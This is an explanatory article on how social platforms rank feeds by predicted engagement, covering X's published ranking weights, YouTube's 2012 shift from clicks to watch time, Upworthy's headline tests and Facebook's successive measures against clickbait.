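# Engagement optimization in recommender systems and how platforms revised their ranking metrics

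## How a feed is ranked and what its metrics stand for

Engagement optimization is the practice of choosing what people see online by predicting what they will do with it. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X each have far more posts and videos than anyone could look through, so each runs a recommender system, software that selects and orders items for each person. The large platforms have built their feeds around predictions of clicks, likes, comments and viewing time, which they can record, because they cannot directly observe whether a person was glad to have seen something.

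Any such action by a user on an item counts as *engagement*. It is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of its designers' actual goal, which here is roughly that people get something they value. Since the early 2010s, several platforms have found their proxy diverging from their users' satisfaction and have changed the metric, often more than once. Most of those changes altered one part of the ranking system, which large platforms build in much the same way.

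### From candidate pool to finished feed

Twitter, which became X in July 2023, offers the best view of that system because it published much of its ranking code in March 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes how the code worked. When a user opened the "For You" timeline, the system gathered about 1,500 candidate tweets, half from accounts the user followed and half from other accounts, which it found through shared communities and past interactions. A lightweight model thinned this pool. For each remaining tweet, a large neural network then used several thousand facts about the user, the author, the tweet and earlier engagement to estimate separate probabilities that the user would reply, retweet, like, open the author's profile, watch the video or react negatively. A final layer combined these probabilities into a single score for each tweet, and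 the system sorted the tweets by score.

Other rules apply before and after the scoring. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) followed one post, a reply by a stranger, through the code that X released in 2025. The post had to be less than 48 hours old and new to the viewer. The model predicted 15 kinds of engagement, and the weighted sum of those predictions became the post's base score. By default, the code then multiplied that score by 0.75 because the viewer did not follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post was a reply, which left 56% of it. Optional filters removed anything that Grok, X's language model, had labelled as spam, gore, violence or adult content. Finally, the code mixed the remaining posts with advertisements and account suggestions.

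Diversity rules stop one author or one subject from filling the screen. According to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one developer's reading of the code X released in August 2026, an author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44%, and later posts keep less, down to a floor of 25%. Another step skips high-scoring posts that closely resemble others near the top. The system selects 50 posts to show the user 35, because later visibility checks will remove some.

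None of these rules predicts engagement. Engineers add them by judgement, and a mature system can hold hundreds. Some have little to do with the viewer's interests. The 2023 code, for example, multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two or four. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "engagement-based ranking", which describes the core of such a system better than the whole.

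### The value function

The layer that turns many predictions into one score is the *value function*. In its usual form it is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a certain action on this item, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. The example here uses two invented posts, a friend's holiday photograph (A) and a provocative claim about parking fines (B), and weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply.

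| Post | Chance of like | Chance of repost | Chance of reply | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, photograph | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.335 | 0.250 |
| B, parking fines | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.475 | 0.220 |

With a reply weight of 13.5, B ranks first, and almost all of its score comes from a 3% chance of a reply. If the platform lowers that weight below 6.5, A ranks first, even though the user, the posts and the accuracy of the predictions haven't changed. Li and Gao likewise treat predicting each reaction as a forecasting task and deciding what a reaction is worth as a judgement by the platform.

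Negative weights work the same way. If a report has a weight of −369, a 1-in-2,000 chance that the user will report B lowers B's score by about 0.18, which is enough to put it below A even with the reply weight at 13.5.

Because the formula is a weighted sum, a higher chance of one action can make up for a lower chance of another at a fixed rate. At the weights above, a one-point rise in the chance of a reply raises a post's score as much as a 27-point rise in the chance of a like. Li and Gao recommend a different formula, which holds a post back until its predicted replies pass some threshold, but the weighted sum has remained the standard.

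### The weights that Twitter and X published

The example uses Twitter's numbers. No major platform had published its engagement formula before Twitter did, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Twitter kept the formula's weights in a file outside the code because engineers adjust them often, so it had to release that file separately. X published a new set of weights in August 2026. The table takes the 2023 values from a copy by the software vendor PostEverywhere and the 2026 values from Social Media Today, which relayed a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code. A dash means that the list for that year has no such entry.

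| Predicted action | April 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | – |
| Copying the post's link | – | 20 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Quote, or share by direct message | – | 5 |
| Following the author | – | 4 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Negative feedback, as one category | −74 | – |
| Block | – | −31 |
| "Not interested" | – | −43 |
| Mute | – | −59 |
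| Report | −369 | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. The claim that circulated after the August release, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), was therefore a misreading of the table. Reports are also very rare, so their weight has to be large for a predicted probability of, say, one in 5,000 to make any difference. A large weight can therefore reflect an action's rarity as much as its importance.

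Between publishing the two sets of weights, X made releases that revealed less. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in the 2025 code, all with a default of 0.0. X did not publish the configuration that held the real values, so readers could see which behaviours the system predicted but not which it rewarded. In January 2026 X published a rebuilt system in which a single model derived from Grok makes the predictions, and a weighted combination of them is still the final score. On 13 August X released the signal weights along with the core ranker and the filters, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports, citing TechCrunch. Outsiders still cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs.

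The 2023 formula gave no credit for merely pausing over a tweet while scrolling. Narayanan approved, arguing that people cannot help staring at trashy material they would never choose to share. The August 2026 code adds a small reward for predicted viewing time, 0.004 per second, so 125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty.

X's ranking formula does not distinguish angry replies from friendly ones. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in a post included in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to users seeing ragebait, meaning posts designed to anger. The month before, X had tried to fix this by raising the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. Bier called this a "15x boost", but the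 code adds 15 points rather than multiplying the weight by 15. He said ragebait fell sharply afterwards but gave no data to support the claim.

X has continued to adjust its ranking. Peter Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the early December 2026 version assigns 0.708 to a like and −55.72 to "not interested". The code also contains labels for posts that fish for replies, and X's description says that predicted replies to such posts do not count towards their rank. Mick could not confirm that this rule is live, because one switch is missing from the public code.

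Such changes may alter a real feed less than the two-post example suggests. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranker in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 US election, then swapped in the August 2026 weights. The two orderings had a rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 means identical. Posts that score well on one kind of engagement tend to score well on the others, so reversals like that of A and B happen mostly between posts whose scores were already close.

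### What platforms measure besides engagement

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) sorts the metrics into six groups, including engagement, and provides the most useful vocabulary for what follows. It presents the conclusions of a workshop of 18 people, most of them from seven large platforms.

*Retention* is how often a user actively chooses to use the platform. It describes users rather than individual items, and is usually measured as daily or monthly active users. Retention can diverge from engagement because an evening of angry argument produces many comments but may lead a person to stop opening the app.

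A *quality signal* is a score for an item that doesn't depend on who is viewing it, and for which higher is clearly better or clearly worse. Examples include scores for spam, toxicity and clickbait. Paid raters assign some of these scores, classifiers trained on the raters' labels assign others, and a few come from simple hand-written rules.

Platforms also survey their users. In an *item-level survey*, they ask about one post or video, for example whether it was worth the user's time. These surveys yield few answers, but the platform chooses at random whom to ask, whereas a small minority of users produces most of the likes and comments. In a *user-level survey*, platforms ask about the whole experience or a general attitude, such as satisfaction with Facebook. Few ranking changes shift those answers enough for an experiment to detect.

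*User controls* are settings that let people change what they see, such as follow, mute, block and "see less like this". At most a few percent of users use the controls other than follow. This low use is poor evidence that people do not care. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to switch the option on, while 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default.

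Any of these measures can be something a platform "maximizes", and the word changes its meaning with the level at which the measure operates. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four:

| Level | What it decides | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Whether a team or the whole firm is succeeding | Daily active users, revenue |
| Holdout goal | What a team achieved over 6 to 12 months, against users who did not get its changes | Change in daily active users |
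| Launch test | Whether one change goes live, after 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, impressions or quality |
| Value function | The order of items on one person's screen | Predicted click, predicted quality |

An executive who denies that the firm maximizes time spent may be telling the truth about the first row, even if its engineers give predicted viewing time a heavy weight in the fourth. It is also hard to translate a goal at one level into a goal at another. Daily active users can't be measured for a single post, so the firm has to estimate which weights on clicks and replies will bring people back next year. Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no agreed method for this. Testing the weights would require many large, long experiments, and data from ordinary use mixes the effect of the ranking with differences between users.

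Such substitutions are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure used as a target tends to stop tracking the goal it stood for. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about British monetary policy in 1975. Replies may be a fair sign of good conversation until a feed ranks by them. The feed then promotes whatever draws replies for any reason, and people who want an audience learn to write that way. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, adds that behaviour, preference and value are separate quantities, and that quick emotional reactions are the easiest responses to predict, so a system trained on behaviour will favour them. Goodhart's law predicts only that the measure and the goal will tend to diverge. How fast they diverge, and whether better prediction makes it worse, depends on the case and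 on some mathematics of selection.

### A/B tests and holdouts

Platforms use experiments to decide on ranking changes. In an A/B test, engineers randomly assign users to two groups, give one group the new ranking and compare what the groups do. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a difference too large to be chance must come from the change. A *holdout* is a longer experiment in which a random group stays on an older or altered ranking for months or years while everyone else receives each new launch. Several platforms keep such groups on roughly chronological feeds, and those users spend less time on the platform.

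The length of a test matters because effects can change sign. Facebook gave one random group of users a ranking with fewer quality signals, and the largest effect came from removing those against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month, as Cunningham and colleagues recount from internal documents, the group was more active by most measures, with impressions up by about 0.4%. After two years it was less active than other users, though no figure is given for the difference. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, total watch time was down 0.5% at three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of the holdout. A two-week test would have favoured the wrong ranking at both companies. These two cases, which became public, show that reversals happen but not how common they are.

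A short test can miss the loss. Suppose a change immediately makes every active user 0.5% more active but drives away an extra 0.05% of users each week. After two weeks, total activity is still up by about 0.4%, and the loss of one user in a thousand is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The gain is gone by the tenth week, and after two years activity is down by more than 4%.

Holdouts can miss a metric's effect on what creators make. Creators write for the ranking that most of their audience has, and people in the holdout see the same posts, so the effect reaches both groups' feeds and may not show up when the groups are compared. The long experiments that workshop participants described measured effects on viewers only.

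## From clicks to watch time at YouTube, up to 2012

In March 2012 YouTube began choosing its recommendations by *watch time*, the total time users spend watching videos, instead of mainly by clicks. This is the first well-documented case of a large platform replacing the metric behind its recommendations. YouTube explained its reasons in blog posts that March, August and October. Much of what people now say about the change, including its best-known figure, comes from Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who took charge of search and recommendations at YouTube in 2011. He recalled it later to journalists in 2015, in a book in 2018 and in a company post in 2021. His accounts agree with the 2012 posts on the reasons, but almost all the detail about 2011 comes from him.

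### Ranking by clicks

Goodrow recalled in his 2021 post for YouTube that in 2008 the site ranked videos by popularity on one big "Trending" page, and most viewing came from searches and shared links. By 2010 it had personal recommendations. *The YouTube video recommendation system* (Davidson, Liebald and colleagues, 2010) describes how the system counted how often people watched two videos in the same session, adjusted for the popularity of each, and treated pairs with a high count as related. The engineers judged the results by click rate and by a "long" click rate, which included only clicks that led to a substantial viewing, so they knew that clicks alone could be misleading. Even so, YouTube acknowledged in March 2012, in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, that the system still served videos "based on the number of clicks they receive".

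Machine learning made that ranking much more effective in 2011. In *Stretch*, a chapter of John Doerr's *Measure What Matters*, Wojcicki and Goodrow (2018) credit Jim McFadden, an engineer in Google's research group who was building a system to select the next video to watch. Goodrow told Shubhi Tandon of Businessworld magazine in 2015 that the system's objective was to maximize views. Views rose a lot, and the team was pleased. Then the engineers looked at whole sessions and noticed that some of those with the most views seemed worst for the viewer.

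Goodrow's example was a user searching for a boxing match. The top result had an enticing thumbnail, but the video was only someone talking about the fight. The user gave up within a minute, tried another, and clicked on four videos before reaching the fight. The system counted each of those clicks as a success, so training it to maximize views led it to recommend videos that delayed users in finding what they wanted. Goodrow compared the system to a rocket booster, which would carry the product off course very quickly if the team pointed it the wrong way.

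According to this account, stronger optimization widened the gap between views and what viewers wanted. This is plausible, but Goodrow gave no count of bad sessions before and after the new system, and misleading thumbnails could attract clicks without machine learning. He had described the boxing video in a 2012 radio interview published by WNYC Studios, so he did not invent it in hindsight. The four clicks appear only in the 2015 version, and the sport in the story had changed to tennis by 2021.

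Some uploaders had learned to exploit the ranking. About a dozen young women, known to other users as "reply girls", posted videos as replies to popular ones, often without addressing the subject. Eördögh reported in *YouTube seeks to shut down reply girls* in March 2012 that they used tags that tricked YouTube into listing their videos prominently, and thumbnails that showed their cleavage. Most viewers left within seconds, but the click had already counted. In *YouTube's traffic still affected by the Reply Girls*, Eördögh cited various sources who said the women earned between a few thousand and 10,000 dollars a month.

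### The change of March 2012

The new ranking took effect around 15 March. It still used clicks, but they were no longer the main factor. In its announcement, YouTube compared the old system to suggesting a television show because many people had flipped past it while channel surfing. Titles and thumbnails did not always describe a video well, and the company had found that watch time was one of the best indicators of engagement.

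Many users took the change as a response to the reply girls. Goodrow told WNYC Studios that it was broader than that and that his team had been working on it since the previous year. *Stretch* supports this by quoting an email he sent to YouTube's leaders in September 2011 with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". He said it took him six months to win the argument. Views were the critical metric for YouTube and its creators, and everyone expected them to fall. YouTube also showed advertisements only before a video began, so fewer starts meant less revenue, at least at first.

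In an August post, YouTube described the new target more exactly. The system now favoured videos that increased the total time a person would spend on the site, including on later videos. A two-minute video that led to half an hour of further viewing could therefore rank above a ten-minute video after which people left. YouTube warned creators that shortening their videos to raise the share that people finished would not reliably help, nor would padding them. The first version may have been cruder. According to MediaPost's *As Views Plummet, YouTube Focuses on Engagement* (2012), a summary of an Ad Age article, YouTube had until then tracked the length of a view only up to 30 seconds, and now tracked two to three minutes. That was long enough to detect viewers who had been misled into clicking, but five-minute and fifty-minute views would still look the same.

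On 12 October YouTube extended the change to search, as The Next Web's *YouTube Search now ranks videos according to time spent watching* (2012) reported the same day. A patent that Google filed in March 2013 describes one way to do this, according to the abstract quoted in cielo24's *Viral Video, Captioning for SEO*. The system collects the sessions in which people made a given search, records how long they watched each video, and uses those times to adjust the video's existing score for that search. The patent does not prove that YouTube's search worked this way, since companies also patent methods they never use.

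### What watch time measures and what it misses

Watch time was a better proxy than clicks. Suppose YouTube offers each of three videos to 100 people who want to see a fight.

| Video | People who click | Average minutes watched | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man talking about the fight, misleading thumbnail | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| The fight | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Rambling boxing gossip that viewers later regret | 10 | 15 | 150 |

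The misleading video ranks first by clicks but last by total minutes watched, because deceived viewers leave early and the system can record when they leave. Clicks reflect what viewers expect from the title and thumbnail, while watch time also reflects what they find after clicking.

Measured by watch time, however, the gossip now ranks above the fight. A minute that someone regrets also counts as much as any other. A video that solves a problem quickly scores lower than a slower one. Colleagues from Google Search raised this last objection before the change. In *Stretch*, Goodrow recalls asking them which of two videos they would show someone who wants to tie a bow tie. One gave precise instructions in a minute, and the other was ten minutes long and entertaining but might not teach the person how. They chose the first, but he wanted to show the second. "By definition, viewers are happier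 watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video", he writes, than all of a one-minute video.

That definition assumes that people who watch longer are happier, which YouTube needed to find out. If the two are linked by definition, no evidence could show that people watched longer without being happier. Goodrow's comparison in the 2012 interview was sounder in principle. He likened ranking by clicks to a camera shop that recommends whatever sells most, and said the shop would do better to learn how much customers liked the camera after buying it. But watch time measures only how long people watched, which doesn't show whether they were glad they did.

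YouTube's leaders later conceded that equal watch time doesn't mean equal value to the viewer. Susan Wojcicki, its chief executive from 2014, asks in *Stretch* which of two videos makes a person happier when both are watched for ten minutes. Goodrow wrote in 2021 that "not all watchtime is equal" and mentioned staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. By then YouTube was also asking viewers to rate videos in surveys.

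### What happened to views and viewing time

Goodrow told Tandon in 2015 that views fell by about 20% in one day. He gave the same figure in Business Insider India's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) and again in 2021. YouTube had reported 4 billion views a day in January 2012 in *Holy Nyans! 60 hours per minute and 4 billion views a day*, so the loss would have been roughly 800 million views a day. Goodrow also said that just as many people kept visiting the site and that watch time rose significantly. If his account is right, about one view in five had depended on ranking by clicks.

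YouTube's posts from 2012 contain no such numbers. The company wrote in August that viewing time had increased "immediately" and had kept growing, and in its October post on search it described the test results as "less clicking, more watching".

Press reports at the time gave larger figures, but they measure something else. MediaPost reported in May that views had fallen by 28% since December while viewing time had grown by 57%, to more than 61 billion minutes in March. Both figures match estimates by the measurement firm Comscore (2012) for Google's sites, mainly YouTube, in the United States. Total viewing time in the table is Comscore's number of viewers multiplied by its minutes per viewer. The December number of videos comes from Bizcommunity's *Top 10 video content properties by unique viewers* and the minutes from Streaming Media's *December Video Rankings*, which both relayed Comscore's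 data.

| Month | Viewers (millions) | Videos viewed (billions) | Minutes per viewer | Total minutes (billions) | Minutes per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | 143.2 | – | 276 | 39.5 | – |
| December 2011 | 157.2 | 21.9 | 472 | 74.2 | 3.4 |
| March 2012 | 146.1 | 15.7 | 425 | 62.0 | 3.9 |
| April 2012 | 157.7 | 17.0 | 435 | 68.6 | 4.0 |

The 57% rise is measured from Comscore's figures for March 2011 to March 2012, and the new ranking was live for only the second half of March 2012. Most of the 28% fall in views also came before the new ranking. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* (2012) noted that views had been falling since January, and YouTube had also recently redesigned the site. The 20% drop does not appear in Comscore's data. If views had fallen by a fifth in mid-March and stayed down, each viewer should have watched about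 a tenth fewer videos in April than in March, but Comscore counted about 108 per viewer in both months. Goodrow's figure covers the whole site, while Comscore's cover only American homes and workplaces, which may explain the difference.

Time per video increased, as YouTube intended, but it had already been increasing for a year. Softpedia put it at 2.96 minutes in March 2011. Monthly minutes per viewer were less steady. VideoNuze's *YouTube's Monthly Time Per Viewer Has Been a Roller Coaster Ride*, which also used Comscore's data, found that they peaked at 525 in July 2012 and fell to 419 by September, slightly below their March level. The September figure was 10.9% higher than a year earlier, while the average across all video sites had risen by 19.8%.

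Comparing months in this way cannot separate the effect of the ranking change from that of the season, the redesign or the growth of online video. A randomized test could, but YouTube did not publish figures from the tests it ran. The outside data therefore do not show how much watch time the change added. Goodrow told Tandon that it brought the second-largest increase in YouTube's history. He also reported in 2015 that hours watched had grown by 60% in a year and that the number of people watching each day was up 40% since March 2014. The growth in daily viewers suggests that retention held up under the new metric, but viewing on phones was doubling every year by then and would have raised both numbers anyway.

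### Which videos lost and which gained

The best evidence about who lost views after the change concerns the reply girls. Two weeks after it, Alejandra Gaitan, the most prominent of them, told Eördögh that her replies now stayed among the related videos for one to five hours instead of a day or two. Her videos had drawn hundreds of thousands of views, but now she struggled to get a thousand. Goodrow remembered a caller who had quit his job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading and now expected to have to go back to work. Goodrow said that most videos with misleading titles and thumbnails began to disappear, but he gave no count.

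Some creators who had not deceived viewers also lost views. Kaleb Nation told Eördögh that his traffic was down by at least 15% and that almost every partner he had spoken to had lost at least 20%. Joe Penna, known as MysteryGuitarMan, had gained 15%. These are reports from a few people after two weeks, and views can fall without viewing time falling.

There is less evidence about which channels gained from the change. By Comscore's count, viewers of the gaming channel Machinima watched it for an average of 65 minutes each in April 2012, the most among YouTube's ten largest partners, while Demand Media's viewers averaged 8 minutes. Ranking by time should favour a channel like Machinima, but those figures don't show that it grew because of the change. Think with Google, promoting YouTube to other companies, reported that the magazine Vice grew from 150,000 views a week to a million during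 2012 with videos that people watched for more than seven minutes on average. It credited two popular videos for the rise. Fortune (2019) reported that, years later, critics inside and outside YouTube said the focus on watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos.

### Hours from television

Watch time also suited a company that wanted to grow. YouTube began its August 2012 post by noting that people watched more than 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household watched several hours of television every day, so YouTube had "a lot of growing to do" to become the most important medium in more people's lives. It also told creators that more viewing meant more opportunities for revenue. Looking back on the decision, YouTube (2017) gave a different reason, describing time as a better way to understand whether a viewer had really enjoyed a video.

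That autumn YouTube's leaders set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, which Goodrow described as a tenfold increase. The target equaled about 20% of the time people spent watching television, according to The Information, and managers told employees that it mattered more than other metrics, including revenue. In February 2026, a lawyer questioned Goodrow about the target before a Los Angeles jury, and he replied that "YouTube is not designed to maximize time", Dawn reported. He had written in *Stretch* that YouTube accepted some changes that reduced watch time, but that after setting the target YouTube never made a change without measuring its effect on watch time.

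## Clickbait in news distribution and the measures against it, from 2012

News publishers on Facebook had a similar incentive to YouTube's reply girls. In the early 2010s, Facebook's News Feed showed links that drew many clicks to more people and placed them higher, so publishers wrote headlines that attracted clicks but revealed little about the article. El-Arini and Tang (2014) called this "click-baiting" in *News Feed FYI*, which announced a measure against it that August. Facebook changed its ranking several more times over the next five years, looking for a signal that separated links people valued from those they only clicked.

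### How Upworthy tested its headlines

The best-known publisher of clickbait was Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012 to win large audiences for causes its founders thought important. Its staff searched the web for videos and other material they believed deserved more viewers, and wrote new headlines for them. In slides from 2012, quoted in Nieman Lab's *Negative words in news headlines generate more clicks* (2023), Upworthy told staff to write 25 headlines for every item, reasoning that desperation would make the last ones inventive.

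Editors chose a few of these, paired each with a picture and tested them against one another. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. When someone visited a page on Upworthy's site, the software showed one of the competing packages at random and recorded whether the visitor clicked. Editors watched the counts on a dashboard and stopped the test when they thought they had seen enough. They usually published the package with the highest click rate, but they could choose a different one or run another test.

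*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) describes one such test. A headline that mentioned a little girl, five cartoons and a heartbreaking answer drew clicks from 0.83% of viewers. The most successful version, at 1.10%, left out the girl and the cartoons and said only that the writer had known which one she would pick, "But It Still Crushed Me".

Many of the winners probably won partly by luck. Between January 2013 and April 2015, Upworthy ran 32,487 tests with 150,817 packages, which visitors saw 538 million times. Each package averaged about 3,600 viewers and 54 clicks, few enough for chance alone to move its click count by about 14% in either direction. If five headlines were equally good, the apparent winner would look about 16% better than it really was. Even the gap between 0.83% and 1.10% could be due to chance in a test of average size.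 The figure labelled "significance" on the editors' dashboard did not measure statistical significance.

The method still made Upworthy famous. According to Matias and colleagues, by the end of 2013 people were sharing its articles on Facebook more often than those of all mainstream American media combined. Columbia Journalism Review's *Viral math* (2014) noted that Upworthy published only a couple of hundred items a month.

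### Which headlines drew clicks

Upworthy's later owner gave the test records to researchers, who could pool thousands of tests and find effects too small for an editor to notice. Robertson and colleagues asked whether negative words attract readers. LMU Munich's *A new take on an old adage* recounts that they began as two teams, which submitted papers on the same data in the same week with almost identical results. The merged team registered its predictions before receiving the main sample of 22,743 tests. Removing tests in which the headline did not vary left 12,448 tests, with 53,699 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. The team counted the words that a standard dictionary lists as positive or negative, and compared headlines written for the same story.

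In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by a relative 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by a relative 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one negative word added about three clicks per 10,000 viewers. An editor would need roughly two million viewers per headline to detect that difference reliably in a single test.

Length had a larger effect than negativity, and the date had a far larger effect than either. The table shows how the odds of a click change when each feature rises by one standard deviation, a measure of its typical spread across headlines. The figures for length and date are the published coefficients converted into percentages, and those for sadness, joy and fear come from a separate model.

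| Feature of the headline | Change in the odds of a click |
|---|---|
| More words | +4.1% |
| Larger share of negative words | +1.5% |
| Larger share of positive words | −0.8% |
| More words of sadness | +0.7% |
| More words of joy | −0.9% |
| More words of fear | −0.7% |
| Later publication | −27% |

The team had predicted that anger and fear would raise click rates as well, but fear lowered them and anger had no clear effect. Matias (2024) summarizes a study of 24,333 headline pairs by Gligorić and colleagues, in which the pronouns "I", "she" and "they" raised click rates and "we" lowered them. Readers have to click on a headline about an unnamed "she" to learn who she is.

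In a reply that Gone Trending reposted, Upworthy objected that the data were ten years old, that the effects were modest, and that using a negative word is not the same as being negative. The last objection has some merit, because the second most common "positive" word in the sample was "pretty", which is often just an adverb, as in "pretty awful". But Robertson and colleagues got similar results with two other dictionaries, and they make no claim about how readers felt. Their experiments show what headlines a publisher will produce if it selects them by clicks.

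Some of the tests were also faulty. Matias reports that between June 2013 and January 2014, Upworthy's web cache probably showed everyone one version for a while and then the next, instead of giving each visitor a random one. This may have affected 22% of the tests. Robertson's and Gligorić's teams each repeated their analyses without those tests and found nearly identical results.

### Time spent after the click, 2014

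Facebook's August 2014 measure against clickbait used what people did after clicking a link. El-Arini and Tang reasoned that people who stayed away for a while had probably found something valuable, and that those who came straight back had not. Facebook also began to compare the number of clicks on a link with the number of likes, comments and shares, because many clicks with little discussion suggested disappointment. To justify the change, the company cited a survey in which, 80% of the time, people preferred a headline that helped them decide before clicking whether to read the article.

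This was close to YouTube's solution of 2012 and had a similar flaw. Digiday pointed out that it could hurt publishers who deliver news efficiently, since someone who wants a football score needs only a few seconds on the page. A publisher could also keep readers on the page longer by putting the answer to a teasing headline at the bottom of a long article. Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook added another signal based on reading time in April 2016, but counted the time only up to a threshold so that long articles would not gain an advantage.

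Upworthy's monthly visitors fell from 87 million at their peak in late 2013 to 49 million in January 2014 and about 20 million that November, according to the site's own count, which NPR obtained for *Upworthy Was One of the Hottest Sites Ever* (2017). This decline is often taken as proof that Facebook's measures worked, but more than half of it came before August 2014. Facebook had made other changes to its ranking in late 2013, and Business Insider found that similar sites such as Elite Daily and Distractify also shrank that December, while BuzzFeed did not.

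Upworthy's leaders gave different explanations for its falling traffic at different times. In 2014 they blamed themselves, according to the Benton Institute's *Upworthy’s Traffic Is Still Headed Down. Blame Us, Not Facebook, Says Upworthy* (2014). Three years later Eli Pariser, the chief executive, told NPR that Facebook had wanted to promote its own content. Readers may also have grown tired of the style. Click rates fell steeply over time in tests on Upworthy's own site, where Facebook did not choose what visitors saw, although changes in who visited could explain part of that fall.

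Upworthy began to adapt in 2014, when it started tracking "attention minutes", the time people spent with its content. In early 2015 it hired Amy O'Leary from The New York Times to produce original stories. AdExchanger's *Upworthy's Original Content Pays Off* reports that O'Leary clamped down on clickbait headlines that March. The same month, co-founder Peter Koechley apologized for having "kind of broke the internet". Upworthy then moved into video, which Facebook was favouring in the feed, as Nieman Lab observed. By 2017 its website still had only about 20 million monthly visitors, but its videos and articles reached about 200 million people a month inside News Feed.

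Other publishers copied Upworthy's headline style while it was succeeding (Ingram, 2015, *Upworthy pivoted, and you'll never guess what happened next*), and many kept using it after Upworthy stopped. In August 2016, Facebook acknowledged that Pages, the accounts of publishers and other organizations, still relied on clickbait.

### Classifying the headlines, 2016 and 2017

Facebook next examined the headlines themselves. *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (Peysakhovich and Hendrix, 2016) explains that staff sorted tens of thousands of headlines, counting one as clickbait if it withheld information needed to understand what the article was about, or if it exaggerated the article and so created false expectations. The system then learned which phrases were common in clickbait and absent from other headlines, much as an email filter learns to recognize spam.

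The resulting penalty applied to whole Pages and websites. If a publisher regularly used such headlines, all its links appeared lower in the feed until it stopped. This gave publishers a reason to change their habits, but it was imprecise, because it also demoted a frequent offender's honest headlines and might miss a site that used clickbait only occasionally. Videos were exempt, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook moves to crack down on 'clickbait' in news feeds* (2016), so publishers already moving to video had an obvious way around the rule.

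In May 2017 Facebook began to judge individual posts as well, so the penalty could now apply to occasional clickbait from respectable publishers. *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* (Babu, Liu and Zhang, 2017) describes a larger set of hundreds of thousands of labelled headlines. Facebook used separate signals for headlines that withhold information and headlines that exaggerate, because the system detected each more accurately alone than both together. Facebook also started testing the system in other languages and had added ten more by December 2018.

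A publisher can respond to such a filter by writing plainer headlines or by finding teasing phrases that the filter has not yet learned. Facebook's announcements give no figures for either response, but they show that the company expected some publishers to keep using clickbait. Facebook's *People, Publishers, the Community* (2019) described stricter penalties, for a set period, for publishers that repeatedly triggered its quality *demotions*, which lower a post's ranking score without removing the post from the site.

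### Click-gap, 2019

In April 2019 Facebook added *click-gap*, a signal that did not depend on wording. Rosen and Lyons (2019), in *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, define it as a mismatch between the clicks a website receives from Facebook and its place in the web graph, a map of which sites link to which. Sites with many links to and from others are near the centre, and sites with few are at the edge.

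Suppose a national newspaper and a six-month-old website each receive 1% of all the clicks that leave Facebook, but thousands of other sites link to the newspaper and almost none link to the new site. Click-gap lowers links to the new site in News Feed because its popularity on Facebook exceeds its standing elsewhere. Facebook took such a mismatch as a possible sign that a site was succeeding in News Feed without having earned authority outside it. Cunningham and colleagues describe click-gap as a measure of a site's traffic from other sources, but Facebook's own definition uses links from other sites.

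The signal works in any language, and a publisher can't improve it by rewriting headlines. The publisher would have to gain links from other sites, which is harder, although people have long bought and sold links to manipulate search engines. There is no good public evidence of what publishers did in response.

Click-gap uses a site's reputation among other websites as a proxy for quality, so it also penalizes sites for being new. The Western Journal, a conservative American outlet, complained that Facebook was punishing publishers for having become skilled at using Facebook. The outlet had a stake in the matter, but its objection has some merit, because click-gap does not distinguish an excellent new site that finds its first readers on Facebook from a junk site that has mastered the feed.

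### Ranking without the quality signals

The best evidence on whether these demotions were worthwhile comes from Facebook's "minimal integrity holdout", a group of users whose ranking used fewer quality signals. These users were slightly more active than others after a month but less active after two years. The lack of demotions for clickbait and ad-filled pages had the largest effect.

A launch test of a week or two would have been too short to show the later loss. A team's review after 6 to 12 months might also have come too early, but the month in which the gain turned into a loss is not public. A plausible explanation for the reversal is that people click on teasing headlines at first and only gradually learn that the feed disappoints them.

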